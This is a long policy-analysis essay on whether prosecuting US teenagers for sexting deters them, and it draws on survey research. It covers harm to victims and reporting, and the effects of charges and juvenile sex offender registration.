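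In *Youth Sexting*, Strohmaier, Murphy and DeMatteo (2014) asked 175 undergraduates at a large university in the north-eastern United States what they had done and known before they turned 18. Sixty-one per cent had not known that sexting could count as child pornography, according to Medical Xpress' *Majority of minors engage in sexting, unaware of harsh legal consequences* (2014), a reprinted press release from Drexel, the researchers' university.

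Both findings could be right, because the questions were different. A 15-year-old may think sexting is illegal in the way that under-age drinking is, and not know that it could lead to a felony charge or the sex offender register. The telephone survey also included many children of 10 to 12, who tend to believe that most things adults disapprove of are illegal. In both studies, young people who had sexted were less likely than those who had not to think it illegal, or to have known the legal consequences.

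Expectations of trouble also fell with age. In the telephone survey, 75 per cent of girls and 66 per cent of boys thought it extremely likely that sexting would lead to trouble at school. Children aged 10 to 12 were the most convinced that it would have consequences. They were also the most willing to report it, with 49 per cent saying they would be very likely to tell the police about a sexting picture, compared with 17 per cent of 16- and 17-year-olds. Older teenagers do most of the sexting. Molla-Esparza, Losilla and López-González (2020), in *Prevalence of sending, receiving and forwarding sexts among youths*, estimated that 4 per cent of 12-year-olds had sent a sext, compared with 21 per cent of 16-year-olds.

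The older teenagers were probably right to expect less trouble. Police and schools mostly learn of a picture when somebody shows it to an adult, and only 2 per cent of the Drexel respondents had told a parent or teacher about a sext they received. Black respondents to the telephone survey were more likely than others to expect trouble with the police, so any deterrent effect may have differed by race.

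Punishment was also slow. Four months passed in Tunkhannock between the confiscation of the phones and Skumanick's letters, and eleven months in Fayetteville between the search of the boy's phone and his plea. Classmates following either case would have seen little happen in that time.

### The fear of a leak

Teenagers worried about sexting mainly because other teenagers might share their pictures. In *The Sexual Landscape of Youth*, Daniels, Dajches and colleagues interviewed 30 girls and boys aged 16 or 17 in Los Angeles and Phoenix between December 2019 and March 2020. Most described a leaked picture as the biggest fear. One girl said she did not send pictures because she would not trust any of the boys with them, and another had stopped after somebody showed hers around. Only three of the 30 mentioned the police, as a possible consequence of a leak.

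The interviewers asked open questions about relationships and norms, so the other 27 may have known about the law without mentioning it. But teenagers who need prompting to remember the threat of prosecution are unlikely to consider it when a boyfriend asks for a picture.

The interviews also suggest why warnings of danger may do little to stop couples from sexting. Several teenagers described sending a picture as a way to show trust, and it shows trust partly because the other person could use the picture to harm the sender. Adding a legal risk to the social one would not obviously make the picture a weaker sign of trust.

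Who asks for a picture also matters. *Nationwide Study on Teen ‘Sexting’ Has Good News, Bad News* (Galoustian, 2019) reports on a 2016 survey by Hinduja and Patchin of 5,593 students aged 12 to 17. When a current boyfriend or girlfriend asked for an explicit picture, 64 per cent of students sent one. When anyone else asked, 43 per cent did. A teenager who is asked has to disappoint a particular person now or take a small chance of being prosecuted months later.

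Hinduja and Patchin (2022) state in a research summary that adolescents "tend not to be deterred by rules and laws". They base this partly on their work with young people and on having once been teenagers themselves. Their data on bullying are better evidence. For *Deterring Teen Bullying*, about 1,000 pupils at two middle schools estimated how likely their school, their parents and the police were to punish them for bullying, and reported whether they had bullied anyone. The threat of punishment by parents seemed to deter them most, and the threat of punishment by the police least.

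The pupils reported their behaviour and their beliefs about punishment at the same time, so the behaviour may have shaped the beliefs. A boy who had already bullied someone and got away with it would naturally rate punishment as unlikely. Still, it is hard to see why this would affect answers about parents more than answers about police, unless parents really did find out more often.

### Students who knew the law sexted less

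The Drexel survey comes closest to directly testing whether knowing the law made a difference. In it, 175 students aged 18 to 22 filled in an anonymous online questionnaire. Of these, 54 per cent had sexted as minors, including text-only messages, and 28 per cent had sent pictures. Those who had known about the legal consequences were significantly less likely to have sexted, though the researchers called the deterrent effect "modest". 59 per cent said that knowing the consequences would have deterred them, or probably would have.

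The 59 per cent figure deserves little weight. A 20-year-old student who has just read on a questionnaire that she might have faced a child pornography charge has good reason to say she would have behaved differently. She knows that answer sounds sensible, and she is imagining the decision without her boyfriend's influence.

The comparison between students who knew about the law and students who did not is better evidence, because it concerns what they did. But it depends on students remembering when they learned about the law, and sexting prosecutions were national news during the years they were asked to recall. Someone who read about a case at 19 may believe she knew at 16. The numbers are also small, with about 68 students who had known, 107 who had not, and only about 49 in total who had sent a picture. Nearly half of the students who had sexted had never sent a picture. Words alone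 are not child pornography, so the law that was supposed to deter sexting did not cover much of the conduct in the main comparison.

The largest problem is that cautious teenagers may be more likely to know the law and less likely to sext. Suppose that 30 per cent of cautious teenagers and 70 per cent of the rest sext, and that the law has no effect on anyone. Suppose also that two-thirds of teenagers who know the law are cautious, compared with one-third of those who do not. About 43 per cent of those who know the law will then have sexted, compared with 57 per cent of those who do not. In a survey, this gap would look like deterrence even though the law had deterred no one.

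There is some evidence that teenagers' caution about the law is part of a broader caution about sexting. In the telephone interviews, the young people involved in sexting were less inclined to call it a crime, and also less inclined to think it would hurt their job prospects, friendships, romantic relationships or family ties. Knowledge of the criminal law cannot explain their answers about friendships, but a more general attitude to sexting could explain them all.

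Deterrence could still explain some of the gap. In Drexel University's *Sexting Among Minors*, Megan Murphy, one of the researchers, said only that "some teenagers might be deterred", which seems fair.

### Sexting rates while the laws changed

If the threat deterred teenagers on a large scale, sexting rates should show some effect. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of separate studies, differ on the trend. A 2018 meta-analysis by Sheri Madigan and colleagues covered 39 studies with data from 2009 to 2015. It found that 14.8 per cent of young people had sent a sext and that the share was rising. Mori, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Are Youth Sexting Rates Still on the Rise?*, pooled 28 studies with data from 2016 onwards and found a rate of 19.3 per cent. They judged this statistically similar to the earlier figure and concluded that sexting had probably levelled off. Molla-Esparza and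 colleagues found a steep rise over much the same period, from 7 per cent in 2009 to 16 per cent in 2014 and 33 per cent in 2018, though the margin of error on the last figure runs from 22 to 46 per cent.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers asked and whom they sampled. In the same meta-analysis, 22 per cent of young people had sent sexual text messages, but 12 per cent had sent images or videos. The share who had sent a sext was 8 per cent in studies with random samples and 19 per cent in the others. A change in the mix of studies could therefore produce an apparent trend even if teenagers' behaviour had not changed.

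Hinduja and Patchin avoided some of this by asking about naked or semi-naked pictures in each survey. Galoustian (2026) reported the latest results in *Study Finds Teen ‘Sexting’ Surge, Warns of Sextortion, Privacy Risks*.

| Year of survey | Who answered | Had sent a naked or semi-naked picture of themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | About 4,400 students aged 11 to 18 in one school district | 7.7% |
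| 2016 | 5,593 students aged 12 to 17, national | About 12% |
| 2019 | National sample of students aged 12 to 17 | 14.3% |
| 2025 | 3,466 teenagers aged 13 to 17, national | 23.9% |

The 2010 figure comes from a single district, so it is better to compare the later surveys. The 2025 survey left out 12-year-olds, who sext least, but that cannot explain the increase, because even 15- to 17-year-olds had a rate of only 18.3 per cent in 2019, lower than the overall rate in 2025. PsyPost's *New sexting study reveals an alarming reality for teens* reports that in 2025 the researchers filled quotas to match the population instead of drawing a random sample, so the 2025 rate may be too high. The increase is harder to dismiss, since they used the same method in 2019.

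None of these sources shows sexting falling during the years when prosecutions were in the news. The threat of prosecution may still have had some effect, because sexting might have grown even faster without it. The American Academy of Pediatrics reported that sexting had grown in step with teenagers' use of mobile phones, and growth that large would hide a modest deterrent effect.

Sexting could also have risen because the law softened, which would suggest that the threat of prosecution had deterred some teenagers. By July 2022, 27 states had passed laws specifically on sexting by minors, many of them to spare teenagers a child pornography charge. These laws reduced the threat in many places, but the American Academy of Pediatrics went too far when it described them as essentially decriminalising sexting, since Hinduja and Patchin list penalties that run from an education course to a felony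 charge. Madigan and colleagues found no difference in rates between geographical regions, which slightly supports the view that phones mattered more than any one country's law. A proper test would have to compare states.

### The missing comparison between states

No published study appears to have compared sexting rates in states that passed a sexting law with rates in states that did not, before and after the change. Researchers have done this for other laws aimed at teenagers. *State laws addressing teen dating violence in US high schools*, for example, used answers from 1,240,211 high school students in 41 states between 1999 and 2019 to see whether physical violence in relationships changed after 21 of those states passed laws on the subject. The other 20 served as the comparison.

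The method is called difference-in-differences. For example, if the share of students sending pictures rises from 12 to 18 per cent in states that pass a lenient sexting law, and from 12 to 16 per cent in states that keep the old law, the estimated effect of the lenient law is the extra two points. Phones, apps and fashions presumably account for the four-point rise in both groups. The method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the new law, which researchers can partly check by comparing their earlier trends.

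For sexting, the survey data are too limited to answer this question. The 2016 survey had 5,593 students, an average of about 110 per state. A study would need roughly 9,000 students in each of four groups (states with and without the law, before and after) to detect a difference of two percentage points from a starting rate of 14 per cent by the usual statistical standards. In practice it would need more, because students in the same state resemble one another. Each survey would also have to include the same question about pictures, and a separate question about passing on somebody else's.

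It would be much more useful to know also whether students knew what the law was and whether they had heard of anyone being charged locally. A change in the law cannot change how much teenagers fear prosecution if they have not heard of it. Enforcement varied so much between counties that a well-publicised prosecution may have mattered more than the text of a statute, and a researcher could compare schools near Tunkhannock or Fayetteville with similar schools elsewhere. A study of either question would have to account for the possibility that a frightening law makes teenagers less willing to admit to sexting, even in a survey, without making them do it less.

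### A clear rule against passing pictures on

The case for deterrence is much stronger for non-consensual sharing than for sexting in general. A boy who forwards a girl's picture to his friends is often showing off, and he can give that up without losing a relationship. The victim is identifiable and has a reason to complain, and the messages can show who sent what. Police were also twice as likely to make an arrest in aggravated cases between minors as in experimental ones.

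Young people seem to regard such a rule as fair, too. Most of the Drexel students supported prosecution in certain cases, such as when someone forwarded a picture to people who weren't meant to see it, though they strongly preferred education and community service to custody. David DeMatteo, another of the researchers, argued that laws work best when they are "clear, consistent and predictable". Child pornography law was none of these for teenagers, because it left so much to the prosecutor. A rule against sharing someone's picture without permission is simple enough to explain in a school assembly.

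The survey evidence does not show that existing laws have deterred teenagers from sharing explicit pictures without permission. In 2016, about 4 per cent of all students had done this. In 2025, a third of those who had received an explicit picture had done so, or about 11 per cent of everyone surveyed. Hinduja and Patchin define the act similarly in both surveys, and it became more common while legislators were passing laws against it. Perhaps few teenagers had heard of the laws, or the effect of phones again outweighed that of the laws. In the Los Angeles and Phoenix interviews, boys also gained immediate status with their friends by showing pictures around.

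Threatening to prosecute teenagers who send nude pictures of themselves can also protect people who forward those pictures, because victims may be afraid to report them. *‘Young People Just Resolve It in Their Own Group’* (Dodge and Lockhart, 2021) draws on 2017 interviews with ten teenagers in Nova Scotia and a survey of 81 adults who worked with young people. One 17-year-old described a school talk at which a social worker and a police officer explained that sending your own nude picture was distributing child pornography. She thought half the students in the gym had probably done it and that none of them would say so in front of a police officer. At the time, no Canadian court had convicted a young person for consensual sexting. Several interviewees said that a victim might not go to an adult for fear of being charged.

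We can't tell from ten teenagers, none of whom said they had been victims, how often fear of prosecution keeps victims quiet. But it can protect the person who forwards a picture wherever the law covers both sending a picture of oneself and forwarding someone else's. Forwarding comes to light mainly when the person in the picture reports it, so a warning that frightens her into silence makes punishment less likely for whoever forwarded it. Any student at S.K.'s school in Maryland who followed her case would have had good reason to keep quiet.

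## What harm did victims suffer, and did prosecution help them?

Judge Wolf in Florida and Billy West in Fayetteville both defended prosecution as a way to protect teenagers by deterring them from taking pictures that could leak. *Cruel to Be Kind* (Muldavin, 2019) criticises this reasoning for doing permanent harm to young people in order to spare them a different permanent harm. Their defence works only if leaks are common and damaging, and if prosecution helps the people in the pictures.

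### How often sexting led to abuse

The best American estimate comes from *How Risky is Online Sexting by Minors?* (Finkelhor, Sutton and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 2,639 people aged 18 to 28 about events before they turned 18. They were drawn from a national panel that the polling firm Ipsos had recruited by post. Twenty-three per cent had sent sexual pictures or videos of themselves as minors. Of these, 37.2 per cent had suffered some form of image abuse, compared with 2.8 per cent of the rest.

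The researchers counted respondents as victims of "image abuse" if anyone had shared a sexual picture of them without permission, taken or made one without permission (which could include an edited picture), threatened to share one, or used threats or strong pressure to obtain one. They also included minors who had willingly shared pictures with someone at least five years older, so a 15-year-old who sent a picture to a 20-year-old boyfriend counted as a victim even if he never showed it to anyone.

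Leaks were less common than image abuse as a whole. Among teenagers who had sent pictures, 11.2 per cent said that another young person had shared a picture of them without consent, and 11.9 per cent said that an adult had. Even if no one belonged to both groups, about 77 per cent had never had a picture passed on, as far as they knew, so most did not suffer the leak that Wolf thought inevitable. Leaks were still common enough to make sexting a real risk, and sending pictures less often helped only a little. Among those who had sent them only a few or several times, 35 per cent had suffered some kind of image abuse.

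Sexting must cause some of the gap between 37.2 and 2.8 per cent, since nobody can leak a self-produced image that does not exist. But sometimes the abuse came first. The researchers asked whether respondents had sent sexual pictures, not whether they had wanted to, so a girl who sent one because her boyfriend threatened her counted as having sexted, and his threats counted as image abuse.

Other factors may have made both sexting and abuse more likely. Early puberty and sexual abuse before the age of 13 each roughly doubled the odds of image abuse. Finkelhor and colleagues adjusted for both, along with bullying, maltreatment and other hardships, and the link between sexting and image abuse remained very strong. They could not adjust for others, such as whether a teenager had a controlling boyfriend. They also asked about abuse before sexting, so victims may have been more likely than others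 to remember sending pictures. Only a fifth of the panel members they invited took part. The thirteenfold difference is therefore probably larger than the added risk to a typical teenager from sending a picture.

### What made the harm worse

Nearly half of the victims who had sexted reported an episode with a high emotional impact. The others were less upset, which fits the accounts that teenagers in Nova Scotia gave Dodge and Lockhart. The teenagers said young people deal with most incidents among themselves and involve adults only when a situation gets out of control.

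The best evidence on lasting effects comes from a larger survey by the same New Hampshire group. *Youth-Produced Images Are the Majority of Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (Finkelhor, Colburn and colleagues, 2026) used this survey to study who makes and misuses the pictures. The researchers recruited 6,204 people aged 18 to 28 through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and deliberately sought out those likely to have experienced image abuse, so the survey cannot show how common it is. Respondents described 4,205 incidents from childhood and said that 29 per cent had a significant or devastating effect on their adult lives. Lasting harm was more likely when the victim was younger, when the abuse went on for longer, and when somebody had taken or shared a picture without consent.

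Harm was also linked to pressure. *How Are Consensual, Non-Consensual, and Pressured Sexting Linked to Depression and Self-Harm?* reports on 2,506 pupils aged 13 to 16 at eight high schools near a large Midwestern city. Consensual sexting was unrelated to depressive symptoms or self-harm, but pupils who had been pressured into sexting reported more of both. According to Psychiatric News' *Teens Coerced Into Sharing Sexual Images Experience Significant Harm*, teenagers who sent pictures in response to coercive requests had worse mental health and more difficulties at school than those who refused. Part of this difference may arise because teenagers who are already depressed find it harder to refuse.

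Non-consensual sharing on its own had only a small measured link with depression in one survey of adolescents. For *Nonconsensual Dissemination of Sexual Images Among Adolescents*, Sciacca, Mazzone and colleagues (2023) surveyed 728 students at five Swedish schools. Forty-five of them, or 6.5 per cent of those who answered the question, said that someone had shared a sexual picture of them without consent. They had more depressive symptoms than other students, even after the researchers allowed for age, gender and sexual orientation, but the sharing explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in scores. The researchers found no clear link with self-esteem. The students answered only once, so the depression may have come first, and 45 victims are too few to rule out an effect on self-esteem.

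Victims' experiences also vary widely around the average. In interview studies from New Zealand, Britain and Denmark, teenagers described girls who lost their friends, blamed themselves, endured sexual insults or changed schools. Sciacca and colleagues cite research in which people blamed girls more than boys for being in a leaked picture and treated boys' pictures as a joke. Boys can suffer serious harm too, and may be less willing to think of themselves as victims. Some adult victims live in constant anxiety because they cannot know whether a picture is still circulating, the injury Justice White described in *Ferber*.

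Some teenagers have died by suicide after pictures of them circulated. *Building a Prevention Framework to Address Teen “Sexting” Behaviors* (Harris, Davidson and colleagues, 2013) lists one such death and a Pennsylvania prosecution among the events that led to a surge of news coverage in 2009. These deaths show how serious the harm can be, but they are a poor guide to most victims' experiences.

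Much of the damage seems to come from how other people react to the picture. If so, blaming the victim is likely to add to it, including when the state blames her by charging her with a crime.

### Why a victim might stay silent

Teenagers in Nova Scotia thought that fear of a charge might keep a victim quiet, and where the law makes no exception for self-produced images, that fear is reasonable. To report someone for sharing her picture, a girl usually has to explain how he got it, and in doing so she may confess to a crime. Even if the officer doesn't want her charged, she cannot take back what she has said. A boy who understands this can use it against her by warning that they will both be in trouble if she tells anyone.

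Most victims of image abuse had made or sent pictures of themselves. In the 2024 survey, people who had sent such pictures made up 23 per cent of the sample but about 80 per cent of the victims, calculated from the published rates. Finkelhor and colleagues found in their 2026 study that the victim had made the picture in 74 per cent of the 3,254 incidents that involved an actual image, and in 75 per cent of those where the abuser was an adult. Not all of these pictures would have been explicit enough for a charge, and some states have exempted teenagers who send their own pictures or reduced the penalty for them. But under an unreformed statute, a typical victim had some reason to worry about being charged.

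Victims' fear of legal trouble was sometimes justified, as it was for S.K. in Maryland and for the girls in Tunkhannock whose pictures boys had traded. *The impacts of sexual extortion on minors*, an Australian Institute of Criminology review of 12 studies, lists involvement with the criminal justice system among the consequences for minors threatened with exposure. Nobody appears to have counted how many American victims faced charges after reporting a leak.

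It is harder to say how many victims stayed silent because of the law, since most victims of online abuse tell no one in authority, whatever their legal position. The 2,639 people in the 2024 survey's panel also described what they did after 1,952 incidents, some from adulthood and many that involved no picture. Police learned of 4.8 per cent of these incidents, and of 14.6 per cent of those in which someone had threatened to share a picture. University of New Hampshire's *UNH Researchers Find Sextortion Leaves Painful Aftermath* (2016) describes a separate survey of sextortion victims, not all of them minors, in which 16 per cent had gone to the police. Shame and self-blame kept many of the others from seeking help.

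If victims failed to report mainly because they feared being charged, adults, who rarely face that risk, would report much more often than minors. In the panel, the victim's age made no significant difference. Police heard about fewer than a hundred of the incidents, so the researchers could have missed a moderate difference. But British evidence also suggests that adults seldom report. The charity SWGfL runs a national helpline for adults whose intimate pictures others have misused, and its *New Survey* reports that about 4 per cent of callers go on to the police.

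Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, asked minors why they had not reported harmful sexual interactions online. Nearly half of those who had not reported thought the incident was no big deal. About one in four was embarrassed or afraid of being judged, one in five feared trouble with their family, and one in five feared trouble with the police. Minors could give more than one reason, so removing the legal risk would not lead everyone who feared the police to report. Still, that fear contributed to the silence of a large share of these victims, even though the law is meant to protect them.

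Victims can also keep fearing prosecution after the legal risk has passed. Besides its private-use exception, Canada now has a separate offence of sharing intimate images without consent, which legislators designed partly so that prosecutors would not have to use child pornography law. Yet Dodge's *Misunderstandings and Intentional Misrepresentations* found that many educational presentations still describe both consensual and non-consensual sharing among young people as child pornography. A victim decides whether to report based on what she thinks the law is, and she may have learned about it only from a police officer's talk at her school.

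### What victims wanted

Victims also worry about how reporting will affect other people. A 16-year-old boy told Dodge and Lockhart about a friend whom someone had secretly photographed in a sexual situation. She had not sent any images herself, so she had no reason to fear charges, and he thought she trusted the legal system. She still kept quiet because she did not want the people responsible to get into trouble, which he thought was too generous. A 16-year-old girl said she would not report a leaked picture even if other students bullied her about it every day, because her mother would be upset that she had sent it.

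Severe penalties can therefore discourage reporting even when the victim faces no legal risk herself. If she thinks telling a teacher will put a classmate on the sex offender register, she has to decide whether he deserves that before she can ask for help with the picture.

According to earlier research with Canadian police officers, teenage victims usually wanted the picture deleted quickly and the bullying stopped, and had little interest in a criminal case. Dodge and Lockhart heard much the same when they surveyed teachers, youth workers, school police officers and other adults. Respondents wanted help to be fast and confidential, with the victim deciding what should happen. Many suggested educating the person who had shared the picture and holding him accountable in a way that was meaningful to the victim, and some supported prosecution in malicious cases. They were describing what they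 thought young people wanted, and people who answer a survey circulated by researchers in this field may be unusually sceptical of the courts. But the demand for deletion is easy to believe, and convicting the boy who first forwarded a picture does not remove the copies in a group chat.

Leaving teenagers to sort things out themselves can also harm them. A 17-year-old girl in the same interviews said that students took sides and fought until the matter died down or somebody left the school, and then someone would bring it up again two months later. Culture Reframed, a group that campaigns against pornography's influence on young people, summarises research in which teenagers who had sent a picture under pressure were less likely to tell anyone than those who had refused. The teenagers whose pictures could be leaked were therefore less likely to have help.

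### When a criminal case can help

Prosecution can help victims most when the abuser will not stop. According to the University of New Hampshire's account of the sextortion survey, perpetrators carried out their threats in 45 per cent of cases, so a victim who says nothing cannot count on being left alone. A school can discipline a pupil but has no authority over an adult stranger, and it cannot make a technology company reveal who is behind an account. Police can get a court order for that information and can seize the phones and computers on which an abuser keeps the pictures. In the 2026 study, victims did not know the age or identity of the person responsible in more than half of the incidents involving a threat to share a picture. For those victims, a police investigation may be the only way to identify the abuser.

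About 30 per cent of people in the national panel whose case reached the police said that officers had done something helpful, though with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from 18 to 46 per cent. Those who were helped most often mentioned that police had investigated, and more than half mentioned sympathy. Nearly half of everyone whose case reached the police called them unhelpful in some way, usually because officers had said there was nothing they could do. A quarter of those who called the police unhelpful felt blamed. These answers cover adults and many kinds of online abuse, but they suggest that many victims who go to the police want them to do more.

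A charge can also help a victim see that what happened to her was a crime and not her fault, but only if the charge matches the wrong done. In Eric Gray's case it did not. Students get a confused message if child pornography charges apply equally to the girl who took a picture and the boy who spread it.

The appeal cases probably make prosecution look worse for victims than it usually was, since Gray, A.H. and S.K. were all charged over pictures of themselves. A boy who forwards his ex-girlfriend's picture, admits it in juvenile court and is told to stay away from her leaves almost no public record, even if the order is what she needed. Wolak and her colleagues did not ask the victims in their aggravated cases whether an arrest had helped, and no later study seems to have done so.

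Even without a change in the law, prosecutors could have made it safer for victims to come forward by announcing that they would not charge anyone who reported the misuse of her own picture. They would have given up little, since they need her evidence to convict the person who shared it.

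## What did prosecution do to the teenagers charged?

Many sexting cases began when school staff confiscated a phone, found pictures on it and gave it to the police, according to *Prosecuting Sexting as Child Pornography* (Levick and Moon, 2010). The Colorado Department of Public Safety reports that in October 2008 a Texas eighth-grader, about 13 or 14 years old, spent a night in jail after a coach found a nude picture that another student had sent the boy. The defendants listed in *A Victimless Sex Crime* (Lampe, 2013) include a 16-year-old who had received unsolicited, partly nude photographs of a 14-year-old schoolmate.

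The statutes allowed very long sentences, up to life in some states, but Lampe found no teenager who had received a long prison term for consensual sexting. Probation, community service and phone bans were more typical. *Sexting repercussions* (Collier, 2009) describes two Ohio 15-year-olds who pleaded guilty to contributing to the delinquency of a minor. Each got 100 hours of community service and 30 days without a phone. The boy also got 30 days of house arrest, and the girl had to write a research paper for the court on the dangers of sexting.

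Probation can be more intrusive than it sounds. S.K.'s probation in Maryland included weekly drug tests and an anger management class, though her offence involved neither drugs nor violence. A minor who misses an appointment or fails a test can be brought back before the judge and punished further for something unrelated to the pictures.

Judges can also order treatment. Good evidence supports some programmes designed for young people who have sexually abused somebody. Letourneau (2026), in *Testimony in Opposition to House Bill 12*, describes a randomised trial that compared 67 youths who received multisystemic therapy with 60 who received the usual services. Problem sexual behaviour fell far more in the therapy group, according to both the youths and their caregivers. But a girl who has photographed herself has no abusive behaviour to treat, so the trial doesn't show whether a treatment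 order would help her.

### What happened often and what was mainly threatened

Contact with the police was by far the most common consequence. Wolak and colleagues found that arrests were unusual when no adult was involved. *The Washington Post* found this reassuring, but Reason's *Sexting by Minors Is Much Less Common Than You Think* objected that police were still investigating hundreds of teenagers a year over consensual exchanges. The objection is fair, because an investigation that ends without an arrest can still involve an interview at school, a call to the parents and a detective looking through private pictures. No researcher seems to have followed up the teenagers in the 470 or so experimental cases a year in which police arrested nobody.

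Some teenagers spent short periods in custody, under house arrest or on electronic monitoring, but the known examples are individual cases, and there is no national count. Long prison terms were almost always threatened rather than imposed. The same was true of sex offender registration in most cases, though a few teenagers did have to register. The evidence on school exclusion is the weakest. The Fayetteville boy missed about two weeks of football, and S.K. stayed out of school for a month after her video spread, but not because the school had excluded her.

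For teenagers who were not put on the sex offender registry, the effect on college, work and housing was probably modest. Many states close juvenile hearings to the public, and some plea deals, including those in Fayetteville, allowed the teenager to clear the record, though employers can more easily find a conviction in an adult court. The severe, lasting damage that critics describe comes mostly from registration.

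### When a juvenile has to register

The federal minimum for registering juveniles does not cover sexting, which falls far short of aggravated sexual abuse. *Registration of Juvenile Offenders* (2019), from the SMART Office, the Justice Department office that oversees registration, explains that an offence reaches that level only if it was a sexual act committed by force, by the threat of serious violence, or by drugging the victim or making them unconscious. A juvenile who meets the test is placed in the most serious of three tiers and must register for life, but may be removed after 25 years with a clean record. Since 2011, states have been free to keep these juveniles off their public websites.

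These limits apply only to juvenile adjudications. Most states require registration when a court tries a minor as an adult and convicts him of a sex offence. In juvenile court, federal law would not have required the Fayetteville couple to register for photographing themselves. Because of the mismatch in North Carolina's age limits, they were charged as adults with felony sexual exploitation of a minor and did not have that protection.

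Many states go further than the federal minimum. The State of Minnesota's *Juvenile Sex Offender Registration*, an undated survey of the fifty states and the District of Columbia, found that 11 did not register juveniles at all. Another 11 left the decision to a judge or board, and 13 registered juveniles only for certain crimes. In South Dakota, a 14-year-old boy had to register for life after non-forcible sex with his 12-year-old girlfriend. *Digitally Branded* (Walker, 2026) notes that Delaware and South Carolina set no minimum age, and that children as young as nine have appeared on public registers.

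Moving to another state can also change whether a young person must register as a sex offender. A juvenile court in Iowa required one young person to register there, and a federal court held that Nebraska could register him too, although Nebraska did not register juveniles from its own courts. A Texas juvenile who moved to California did not have to register in California.

The Ohio Supreme Court in 2012 and the Pennsylvania Supreme Court in 2014 ruled that automatic lifetime sex offender registration of juveniles was unconstitutional. Indiana allows registration of a juvenile only after a hearing with clear and convincing evidence. According to the Juvenile Law Center's *Most States Require Some Youth To Be on Sex Offender Registries*, some people in six states can still never get off the registry, and more than 200,000 people are registered for offences they committed as children. That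 total covers all sexual offences, so it doesn't show how many people are registered because of a picture.

### What registration involves

A registered teenager must keep his photograph, address, school and employer up to date with the authorities, often for decades, in every jurisdiction where he lives, works or studies. Failing to comply is itself a crime, as ATSA's *Registration and Community Notification of Children and Adolescents* points out. A teenager who forgets to report a new address can therefore commit a second offence without doing anything sexual.

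Walker reports annual registration fees of $75 to $200 and an average total compliance cost of $800 to $2,000 a year. Many places bar registrants from living near schools or parks, so the whole family may have to move. Schools may expel a registered pupil or refuse to admit him. Many colleges ask applicants whether they are registered, and a registrant may lose access to campus housing and financial aid. Jobs with children and in health care are often closed to him. If his entry is public, commercial websites can copy it, and the copies may stay online after the state removes the original.

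Some of this evidence concerns adults. Walker cites a study in which 80 per cent of landlords rejected or heavily restricted applicants with sex offences, but landlords may be more lenient with a 19-year-old who offended at 15. In states that keep juvenile registry entries confidential, a landlord may never learn of the offence. The legal duties of registration are the most certain part of the burden because they are the same for every registrant in a given tier.

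### Whether registration prevented anything

The strongest research on juvenile registration comes from South Carolina, which began registering sex offenders, including juveniles, in 1995. *Influence of Sex Offender Registration on Juvenile Sexual Recidivism* (Letourneau, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2009) examined whether registered boys reoffended less. Because a boy can go on the register some time after his first offence, the researchers compared the risk of a new offence at each point in time between boys who were then on the register and boys who were not.

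They found no evidence that registration reduced reoffending, but moderate to strong evidence that it raised the risk of new charges. Letourneau testified that the new charges were typically for minor matters, such as public order offences, and that convictions did not rise. She thinks the most likely explanation is that police watch registered boys more closely. Registration may also have made some of them behave worse, but then one would expect more convictions too.

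A second study tested whether the threat of registration deters boys who have never offended, which it might do even if registration has no effect on those already caught. Letourneau, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2010), in *Do Sex Offender Registration and Notification Requirements Deter Juvenile Sex Crimes?*, used juvenile justice data from 1991 to 2004 to check whether the trend in juvenile sex crimes changed after the policy began in 1995 or after the state revised it in 1999. They found no deterrent effect. Because the study covered a single state, something else that happened there in the same years could have hidden an effect. But later studies of other states, including one that used Maryland data, also found no effect on first offences.

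Few of these boys reoffended anyway. *Quantifying the Decline in Juvenile Sexual Recidivism Rates* (Caldwell, 2016) reviewed 106 studies of 33,783 juveniles. The average rate of sexual reoffending was 2.75 per cent in studies from 2000 to 2015, down from 10.3 per cent in studies from 1980 to 1995. *Sex offender registration and notification act with adolescents* (Alexander, Falligant and colleagues, 2023) puts the overall average at about 5 per cent over roughly five years. Letourneau reports a rate of just under 3 per cent in South Carolina over an average of nine years.

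Reoffending is so rare that any benefit from registration would be hard to detect. If registration halved reoffending, from 2.75 to about 1.4 per cent, researchers would need about 1,700 registered boys and 1,700 unregistered boys to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. The South Carolina result therefore doesn't rule out a modest benefit. But even a halving would mean only about 14 fewer reoffenders for every 1,000 boys registered, and the other 986 would bear the burdens of registration without any change in whether they reoffended.

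The fall in juvenile reoffending from 10.3 per cent is harder to interpret. Better treatment may explain some of it. Courts may also have begun handling more minor offences, bringing in boys who were unlikely to reoffend. Either way, when legislators wrote registration laws in the 1990s, studies put juvenile reoffending almost four times as high as recent studies do.

### The well-being of registered boys

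Letourneau, Harris and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Juvenile Sex Offender Registration on Adolescent Well-Being*, surveyed 251 boys aged 12 to 17 who were in treatment for harmful sexual behaviour, 73 of whom were registered. Compared with unregistered boys of similar age and race whose offences were about equally serious, registered boys were four times as likely to say they had attempted suicide in the past 30 days. They were also five times as likely to say an adult had approached them for sex in the past year, and twice as likely to report being sexually assaulted in that time.

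These ratios are alarming, but they are based on small numbers. For example, if three of the 178 unregistered boys had attempted suicide in the past month, a fourfold rate would mean that five of the 73 registered boys had. Two or three different answers would change the ratio a lot. The boys answered only once, so the survey cannot show whether their problems began before registration. Courts may also have registered boys who were already in more trouble, in ways that age, race and offence do not capture.

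A plausible explanation for the findings on adults is that anyone can use a public registry to find out where a vulnerable boy lives. In another survey that Letourneau describes, 265 practitioners from 48 states who treated such young people believed that registration led to worse mental health, harassment, trouble at school and unstable housing. These practitioners see the boys regularly, and their opinions agree with the survey of the boys themselves, but many treatment providers probably disliked registration to begin with.

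Letourneau led much of this research and also campaigns against juvenile registration, but other groups have reached similar conclusions about reoffending. Her testimony cites studies by Caldwell and by a separate team that included DeMatteo, one of the Drexel researchers on sexting. The evidence is strong that registration does not make the public safer, and weaker that it causes suicide attempts. The possible link to suicide attempts is still worrying enough that a legislature should want good evidence of a benefit before registering any 14-year-old.

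### Whether the findings apply to pictures

Almost all of this research concerns boys who had committed offences in person. Alexander and colleagues stress that juvenile sexual offences vary widely, from sexting and indecent exposure to rape, but the studies do not report results for image offences separately.

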